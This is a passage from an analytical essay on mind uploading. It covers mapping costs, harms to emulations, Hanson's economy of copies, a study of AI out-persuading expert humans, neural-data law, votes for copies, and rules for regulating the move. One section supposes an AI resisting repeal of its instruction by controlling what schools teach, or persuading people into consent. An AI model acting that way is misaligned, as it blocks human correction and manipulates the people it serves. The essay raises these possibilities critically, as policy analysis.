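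### The price of a map

Falling cost estimates for mapping a whole mouse brain show how fast part of this field might move. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing software's mistakes. The software may join two neurons that only touch, or lose a thin branch halfway along, and one wrong join can corrupt the map of a whole circuit. Schons now describes a way to make the same map for $100 million in about five years.

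AI accounts for much of the expected fall in cost. Correcting mistakes made up at least 97 percent of the Wellcome estimate, and Google's PATHFINDER software now does much of that work automatically. But even if corrections were free, the rest would still cost $200–300 million, so imaging has to get cheaper too. One new method uses a polymer to swell the tissue to twenty times its normal width, which lets researchers use light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. Another gives each neuron its own colour, which makes it easier for software to follow.

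A human has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 1,200 times as many as a mouse, which has about 70 million.

| Estimate | Cost per neuron | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome report, mouse | $100–300 | $7.2–21.3 billion |
| Recent zebrafish work, applied to a mouse (arithmetic) | $100 | $7 billion |
| Schons, mouse | $1.40 | $100 million |
| Schons's figure, applied to a human (arithmetic) | $1.40 | About $120 billion |

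The zebrafish figure, from Zanichelli and colleagues, is what mapping recently cost in practice. At that rate, mapping a mouse brain would still cost about what Wellcome said. The $100 million forecast assumes costs will fall roughly another seventyfold, which new methods may well achieve but haven't yet. The McGovern Institute reports a more conservative expectation, that the mouse will take 10 to 15 years.

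Scaling up by neuron count also underestimates the cost of mapping a human brain. Human neurons are more spread out than a mouse's, so a human brain has about 2,500 times the volume, and microscopes have to image all of it. Either way, a first map of one person's brain would cost more than almost any scientific project in history, and it would still show only the wiring. Later maps would presumably be cheaper, but the price would have to fall a long way from over $100 billion before an ordinary dying patient could use the treatment.

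### Which benefits need a new substrate

People who want to leave biology behind usually list several benefits, and they differ a lot in how far they depend on leaving.

| Claimed benefit | Closest biological route | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from disease | Drugs, tissue grafts, and implants that assist a living brain | Has a biological substitute |
| Longer life | Slowing ageing and replacing worn-out tissue | Has a biological substitute, though nobody has shown that it works |
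| Backup after a fatal accident | None, since a clone would have no memories | Needs leaving biology |
| Much faster thought | Stimulants and training, with small gains | Needs leaving biology |
| Travel within the solar system | Shielding, life support and perhaps hibernation | Has a biological substitute |
| Travel to other stars | Ships on which generations live and die | Speculative |
| Keeping pace with AI | AI assistants and better brain-computer interfaces | Speculative |

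Treating disease is the strongest reason to develop this technology, but it gives the least support for leaving biology, because living tissue may also relieve patients' symptoms. In 2025 Viviane Tabar and colleagues reported transplanting dopamine-producing neurons grown from stem cells into 12 people with Parkinson's disease. The procedure appeared safe, and movement improved most in those who got the higher dose, although the trial had no comparison group. If such transplants can repair brains, these patients would lose little under a rule to stay biological.

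Longer life is harder to classify. A biological brain might last for centuries with enough repairs, or its memories might not survive them. In the second case, only a new substrate would offer the longer life people want, with their memories intact. Even a perfectly maintained brain can be destroyed in an accident, which is why backup is listed separately. A backup is worth having only if the restored copy would be the original person, or if that person cares about having a successor who remembers her life.

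A mind running on electronics could think faster than a brain because its signals would travel faster. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, while signals in electronics travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, and no drug will close that gap. But the Fudan simulation ran 120 times slower than real time, even though it left out most of the biology, so an upload might think more slowly than biological people in its early years.

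An uploaded mind could in principle travel to the nearest star as a radio signal in a little over four years. A body travelling at the speed of the Voyager 1 probe would take about 75,000 years. But someone would first have to send a receiver and a computer there by spacecraft.

Even if uploading made humans faster, they might still fall behind AI, only more slowly. People who call uploading urgent tend to cite keeping pace with AI as the benefit, since uploads might outcompete everyone else. But an emulation would still have the layout of a human brain, which evolution shaped for other purposes, while engineers can redesign an AI system from scratch.

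How much people alive today could lose under the rule therefore depends on when emulation arrives. If Schons is right, those who are young now could lose a real chance to back up their minds and live much longer. If emulation arrives around 2125, as the median neuroscientist estimates, nearly everyone now alive will have died first, and only those whose brains have been preserved could lose anything.

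### What could go wrong for an emulation

The same technologies would create harms that no biological person faces. An upload is a file, so a thief could copy it and leave the original in place, and the uploaded person might never find out. The short story "Lena" (2021), by the writer qntm, takes the form of an encyclopedia entry about the first successful human upload. He agreed to the scan, but not to the spread of his copies around the world or to their use as workers. The entry drily explains how to get useful work out of them before they become distressed.

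Preserved patients would be especially vulnerable to having their minds stolen and copied. A woman who has her brain preserved in 2030 can leave instructions, but she can't know who will own the storage company a century later or what the law will be. A court could order a thief to delete his copies of her mind, but it would be very hard to check that he had.

Faulty emulations may be a bigger worry, because they could happen without anyone meaning harm. If engineers ran a scan with accurate wiring but no working rules for how connections change, the emulation might talk fluently about the scanned person's childhood but be unable to form new lasting memories, like a patient with severe amnesia. A missing hormone might leave the emulation in constant panic. Whether it would feel that panic depends on which side is right in the dispute about consciousness, but engineers who expect their emulations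 to be conscious can't use that doubt as an excuse.

Testing makes this problem worse. The Carboncopies standard requires engineers to compare a running emulation's inner activity with that of a real brain, so they would find many faults only by switching the emulation on, and they might need hundreds of attempts. The volunteer can consent to the scan beforehand, but each faulty version might wake up and want to withdraw, and might be too distressed to say so.

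Anders Sandberg, who has studied brain emulation for decades, proposed in "Ethics of Brain Emulations" (2014) that researchers should assume an emulation can feel whatever the original could, until they have good evidence that it can't. They could then give it simulated painkillers, as they would give real ones to a laboratory animal. They could also test single brain regions before whole brains, and keep each run short.

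Another harm is losing a company's support, which already affects people with implants. Second Sight fitted more than 350 people with a retinal implant called Argus, then stopped supporting it when the company ran into financial trouble around 2020. Some lost their artificial sight because their implants failed and nobody could repair them. An upload would depend on a company to run her whole mind, and she could die if it went bankrupt.

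A ban on leaving biology would prevent all of these harms to uploads, but narrower laws could prevent many of them while still letting dying volunteers upload. For instance, lawmakers could forbid running an emulation without the person's recorded consent, or require companies to set aside money to keep their uploads running. Neither kind of law would protect emulated mice, which researchers expect to build decades before the first human emulation.

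## Consent and pressure when AI drives the change

A law can require a person's recorded consent before anyone runs their emulation. But that consent means less if they gave it because they could no longer afford food, or because an AI more persuasive than any human talked them into it. It might not matter at all if their government had already let an AI decide for everyone.

### An economy of copies

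In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) works out the economic pressure in detail. He supposes that engineers learn to emulate brains before they learn to build human-level AI. In his example, a contract lawyer has uploaded, and somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would own nothing, but it could earn a lawyer's wage, so she thinks its life would be worth living and agrees. If wages were high enough, she would agree even if the copy had to start life in debt for its own hardware.

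Anyone who reasons like her will keep making copies until pay falls to the lowest level they would accept. Hanson thinks a few such people would be enough to push pay that low. There would then be more contract lawyers than ever, a large share of them copies of one woman, and many of the original lawyers would be out of work. Retraining wouldn't help them for long, because copies could borrow money and learn the new trade too.

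This could affect people who never wanted to upload. To take made-up numbers, suppose a biological lawyer earns £60,000 a year and needs £20,000 to live, while an upload needs £2,000 for computing.

1. A dying lawyer uploads. She gains a life and nobody loses anything.
2. She copies herself, because each copy can earn far more than it costs to run. The copies are glad to exist.
3. Clients hire the copies, who charge less.
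4. The copies compete with each other, and pay falls below £20,000 and keeps falling towards £2,000.
5. Biological lawyers with savings live on them. A lawyer without savings can't pay for food and rent, but she could still find £2,000 for computing.
6. She uploads. There is now one fewer customer for grocers and one fewer voter who needs a hospital, so staying biological gets slightly harder for everyone else.

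Nobody in this story threatens or deceives anyone. Something similar happens when most people in a town buy cars. The shops move to the ring road, the bus company cuts its routes, and eventually a woman who hates driving buys a car too. She chose to buy it, but that is poor evidence that she likes driving.

Uploading wouldn't get the lawyer her job back, since clients can already hire as many copies of a better lawyer as they want. In Hanson's economy, ordinary people are under pressure to upload because living as an upload costs so little. Governments would be tempted to encourage them, since a government that pays £20,000 a year to keep an unemployed man alive could save £18,000 of that by persuading him to upload.

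### How far to believe it

Hanson later expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em*, in which most emulations ("ems") live in a few dense cities, earn close to subsistence wages and exist only as temporary copies, deleted after a short task. According to Fitch's interview with Hanson, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, the book puts the odds of its forecast being completely accurate at less than one in a thousand.

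Hanson expects biological humans to live comfortably on the margins of this economy, because total wealth would grow enormously and they would own part of it. A post on Econlib describes near-complete agreement with him that humans would consume well above subsistence, even though wages for both humans and machines would fall to that level. But Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* calls this too optimistic, because uploads that clever should find a way to take the humans' income.

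Retired people already live on investments among younger and stronger people who could rob them but mostly don't. Human investors would need that protection to last, though, and Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that wars and expropriations might continue at their historical rate, but measured on digital timescales. If a society expropriated the rich once a century and ran a thousand times faster than ours, a human investor would have to survive an expropriation about every five weeks. Hanson's answer also doesn't help people who have no investments. A minimum wage could help them, as he accepted when Gizmodo asked him, but a country that set one high enough for humans would lose work to countries that didn't.

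The assumption that emulation comes before human-level AI now looks doubtful. Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) notes that deep learning dominates AI research, while progress towards detailed emulations of the human brain is modest by comparison. If AI systems come first, they can drive wages down without anyone uploading, and uploads would have to compete with them too. People would still be tempted to upload to save on living costs.

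### Displacement by minds that share our values

Digital minds might displace biological humans without being greedy or hostile. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy one human needs for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year. An upload who wanted to save as many lives as possible would find it hard to justify giving that energy to the human.

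Treating uploads and biological humans equally could be deadly for the humans. Suppose a country spends £20 billion a year on a basic income for a million biological citizens, which gives them £20,000 each. If nine million uploads then become citizens with an equal claim, everyone gets £2,000. Uploads could live on that, but the biological citizens the policy was designed for would starve.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ideas, that one digital mind could have a stronger claim than a human and that a great many digital minds could have one collectively. I think this objection matters because the basic income example requires only large numbers of digital minds. We don't usually think a small group loses its claim to expensive care when the rest of the population grows. Keeping a dialysis patient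 alive costs far more than keeping her neighbours alive, and a decent country pays anyway. Uploads who shared our values might feel the same about feeding biological humans. But the analogy is limited, because dialysis patients are few, the country is rich, and the other claimants can't be copied by the million.

### An adviser that out-argues experts

Suppose nobody is short of money, and a woman asks an AI whether she should upload. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) suggests that the AI might influence her enough to make her consent less meaningful.

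They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 typed conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Participants weren't told which they were talking to. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders had strong incentives to do well, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most groups, and the debaters chose the topics.

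| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and seen what it would have said in their place. The last figure compares them only with the AI in the same experiment. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers raised the average gift by about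 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence.

The AI seems to have won by writing more, and faster. It answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. People changed their minds more when a persuader made more claims that could be checked. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the inaccurate ones worked about as well.

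That is worrying for someone deciding whether to upload. Persuasion doesn't in itself threaten consent, since a doctor who gives a patient good reasons to have an operation helps her. But the patient can ask how many people survived the operation. If an AI tells someone that people survive uploading and enjoy life afterwards, neither she nor anyone else can check those claims. Schneider proposes that sellers disclose the dispute about identity, but this wouldn't help much if the seller's AI mentioned the dispute once among forty other claims.

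The experiments are limited because nobody's life, body or savings depended on the outcome. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, and the participants were paid volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test an adviser that someone has trusted for years, or two AIs arguing opposite sides in front of the same person. A woman might resist much harder when the subject is her own death, or she might give in more easily to a system that knows her fears, although the evidence on tailored messages is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts one study in which matching messages to people's psychological profiles made the messages significantly more persuasive with another that found only small effects.

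When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This is a good argument for a waiting period. If a woman has to confirm her decision after six months in which the seller's AI may not contact her, much of its influence should have worn off. A patient with six weeks to live can't wait that long, but she could talk to a slowed-down adviser that works for her and not for the seller. Anyone considering the change needs the same protection from an AI run by a church or an insurer that wants to talk them out of it.

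Even fully informed consent can fail once people can be copied. A critic writing for Econlib (2016) asks why ems wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. Suppose one volunteer in ten thousand will agree to work every waking hour for nothing, and a company copies him a million times and ignores the rest. A survey of its workers would find that practically all of them consent, but only because the company chose them for it. Bostrom and Shulman similarly warn that a market for compliance could turn one unusually compliant individual into an enormous exploited underclass. They still think an AI that can give informed consent shouldn't work without it, but they don't consider consent enough.

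### What to tell a powerful AI

A government might give up on guiding millions of separate choices and hand the task to an AI more capable than its officials. The government would then have to decide what to tell the AI to do.

An AI could misapply the instruction "keep humans biological." If it took "biological" to mean living tissue, it might refuse a stroke patient an artificial hippocampus, or remove implants that people already have. It might instead take the instruction to require only a living human organism, and let someone replace every neuron as long as the heart kept beating. The instruction could also outlast the reasons for it. Suppose people in 2150 had excellent evidence that chips support consciousness and wanted to repeal the rule. Repeal would lead to fewer biological humans, so an AI that followed the instruction strictly would have a reason to prevent it, perhaps by controlling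 what schools taught. Bostrom and Shulman expect that AI could enforce constitutions and treaties permanently. They advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove people's will to reverse them.

The goal "maximise welfare" is worse. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that once super-beneficiaries exist, simple utilitarianism would require transferring all resources to them and letting humanity perish if we are no longer useful, though they don't recommend this. An AI that acted this way would also be risking everyone's lives on one theory of consciousness being right. Requiring people's consent might give the AI a reason to persuade them to agree.

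Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent. Someone who cares only about total welfare would lose almost nothing by accepting it. Humans might get over 90 percent of the benefit they would get from having everything, because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich. But the timing matters, because the economy would have to grow to ten thousand times its current size before 0.01 percent of it matched what humans produce now. If an AI applied this split to today's economy, each person would get a dollar or two a year.

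I think a better instruction would protect people's ability to choose. The AI would keep a decent biological life available to anyone who wants one, let adults leave that life once certain safeguards are met, avoid campaigning for either side, and accept later changes to its instructions. Words like "decent" and "campaigning" are vague, and nobody knows how to guarantee that a very capable AI would follow the instruction as intended.

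Engineers could also try to design digital minds that want to protect biological people, but Bradley and Saad argue that making conscious minds safe for us could easily wrong them. They imagine a company that builds Emma, an emulation based on thousands of brain scans. Its engineers erase her memories, trick her into thinking she has escaped to see what she does, and induce fear whenever she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. Bradley and Saad conclude that people should delay creating such minds until someone resolves these problems. The woman considering an upload should refuse if making her safe for her neighbours would require anything like Emma's training.

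### The law so far

Few laws deal with uploading, but some protect brain data. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells brain-reading headsets, to delete data it had collected from a former senator. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. Supporters call these protections neurorights.

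Neural data laws mainly protect people from having others read or misuse their brain data. They fit uploads awkwardly because they treat the data and the person as different things. Legislators wrote these rules for headsets and had no reason to consider whether a woman who survives a brain scan could demand that the company delete the recordings, if her upload depends on them and would be deleted too.

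In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent, advises against non-medical use on children, and warns about employers using the technology to monitor staff. The warning about employers is the most relevant to Hanson's world, because it recognises that someone who needs her job isn't entirely free to refuse.

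The law on killing matters more for now. Thomas Donaldson, a Californian mathematician with a brain tumour, wanted a cryonics company to freeze him before the tumour destroyed his mind. In 1992 a state appeal court ruled that he had no constitutional right to help with this. California and several other American states have since legalised assisted dying for terminally ill patients, but patients must take the drug themselves. A technician who pumped fixative into a living patient, or destroyed her brain to scan it, would probably be guilty of homicide even if the patient had asked for it. Countries such as Canada and the Netherlands let doctors give the fatal drug, but their laws are meant to relieve suffering, not preserve brains. Laws written for other purposes would therefore already make destructive uploading illegal almost everywhere.

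### Votes for people who can be copied

Suppose a town of 10,000 voters favours one candidate by 5,100 to 4,900. If a supporter of the losing candidate uploads and makes 201 copies of himself, and each can vote, his side wins. Hanson wrote in 1994 that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes, and *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong post, later asked readers how much of democracy could survive if voters could copy themselves. The principle of substrate non-discrimination rules out solving the problem by denying uploads the vote.

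Shulman and Bostrom test such rules by asking whether we would accept them for ourselves. If people could get a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, every country would limit how many they made. Governments might ration permits, or require parents to set aside enough money to support each child. By the same test, someone who copied herself might have to share her vote with her copies.

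Sharing one vote among a person and her copies works well at first. If a woman makes 999 copies of herself, all thousand want the same thing, and together they still have one vote's worth of influence. But after thirty years, one may be a judge and another a nun, each with a thousandth of a vote, though they are now as different as sisters, who would each have a full one. I would give each copy a full vote after a long period of separate life, perhaps eighteen calendar years, so that fast uploads couldn't qualify within a week. A quota on new copies would also be needed to stop anyone from making them to win an election eighteen years later. Bostrom and Shulman say that once people can mass-produce minds that support any cause, societies must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the mass production. Regulating production seems better to me, because it avoids creating a class of people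 with fractional rights.

Another proposal is to give digital minds their own territory, where they govern themselves and have no vote in ours. This would protect biological voters, but an uploaded woman who still lived with her biological husband would lose her vote in the place where they live. Some people think these proposals don't go far enough. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that Bostrom and Shulman seem to be adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which its basic categories won't survive. Those categories still fit an upload who makes one copy, or none, quite well, though they may not fit minds that merge and split every hour.

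### Five rules and four cases

Lawmakers could ban moving human minds out of living tissue, or make biological life the default and let adults opt out. They could instead allow only reversible changes, declare a moratorium with stated conditions for ending it, or rely on consent alone.

| Rule | Memory prosthesis | Dying patient who asks to be scanned | Mass migration under economic pressure | Upload who wants a body again |
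|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Allowed only if the rule tolerates some artificial parts | Refused | Prevented where the ban holds, though people may stay poor | Welcome in principle, but the law may not recognise her |
| Biological default with opt-out | Allowed on request | Allowed on request | Prevented only if staying biological is affordable | Allowed, perhaps with public help |
| Reversibility requirement | Allowed if removing it leaves her no worse off | Refused on a strict reading | Mostly prevented, since scanning destroys the brain | Allowed, and someone must keep a way back open |
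| Moratorium with stated conditions | Allowed if it covers only whole minds | Refused unless the dying are exempt | Postponed | Unaffected |
| Consent alone | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if she can pay |

The memory prosthesis raises few problems unless a ban is badly drafted. A reversibility requirement also permits it, because the stroke has already destroyed the tissue and removing the device would return the patient to her condition before the implant.

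The dying patient is a harder case for a rule that requires reversibility. A destructive scan is irreversible, but so is her death from cancer, so a sensible version of the rule would compare the scan with what will otherwise happen to her. A moratorium could exempt her for the same reason. Only a ban would have to exclude her permanently, and her case seems to me the strongest reason against one.

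Consent alone is not enough in a mass migration, because everyone in the story about the lawyers consented. A default with an opt-out does better only if staying biological is a real option, which requires an income that covers food and rent. The country in the earlier example could pay each biological citizen £20,000 and each upload £2,000, since their needs differ. It could afford this only if anyone who made a copy had to pay for its upkeep.

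A moratorium would give lawmakers time to pass such laws. The writer in Scientific American sees a case for delaying even some of the research that could lead to uploading, but admits that the same research helps medicine. Hanson thinks it would be better to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, than to delay them. The conditions for ending a moratorium must be achievable. If it lasted until scientists proved that uploads are conscious, it could last forever and amount to a ban. Better conditions would be that an emulated mouse remembers a maze the living mouse had learned, that the law guarantees a biological income, and that parliament has settled the rules on copying. The moratorium should also lapse after about ten years unless parliament votes to renew it.

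An upload who wants a body again could get a robot one fairly easily. For a biological one, somebody would have to grow a new brain and wire it like hers, which may be harder than scanning the old one was, and she would again face the question of whether she would survive the move. No rule can guarantee her a safe return. Consent alone would give her permission to return but not the means to pay for it. A reversibility requirement could at least oblige companies to store her genome and protect her savings from her creditors.

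I would choose the biological default with an opt-out, guarantee the income, and add a moratorium on making copies of people for sale or hire. In Hanson's story the lawyer's upload harms nobody until she starts copying herself, and the problem with votes also begins with copying. Dying patients could still be scanned. But to enforce the moratorium, governments would have to inspect privately owned computers, as Bostrom and Shulman accept they must in a world with digital minds, and many people would hate that. The moratorium also wouldn't stop companies from copying AI systems that were never human, so the lawyer might lose her job anyway and still need the income.
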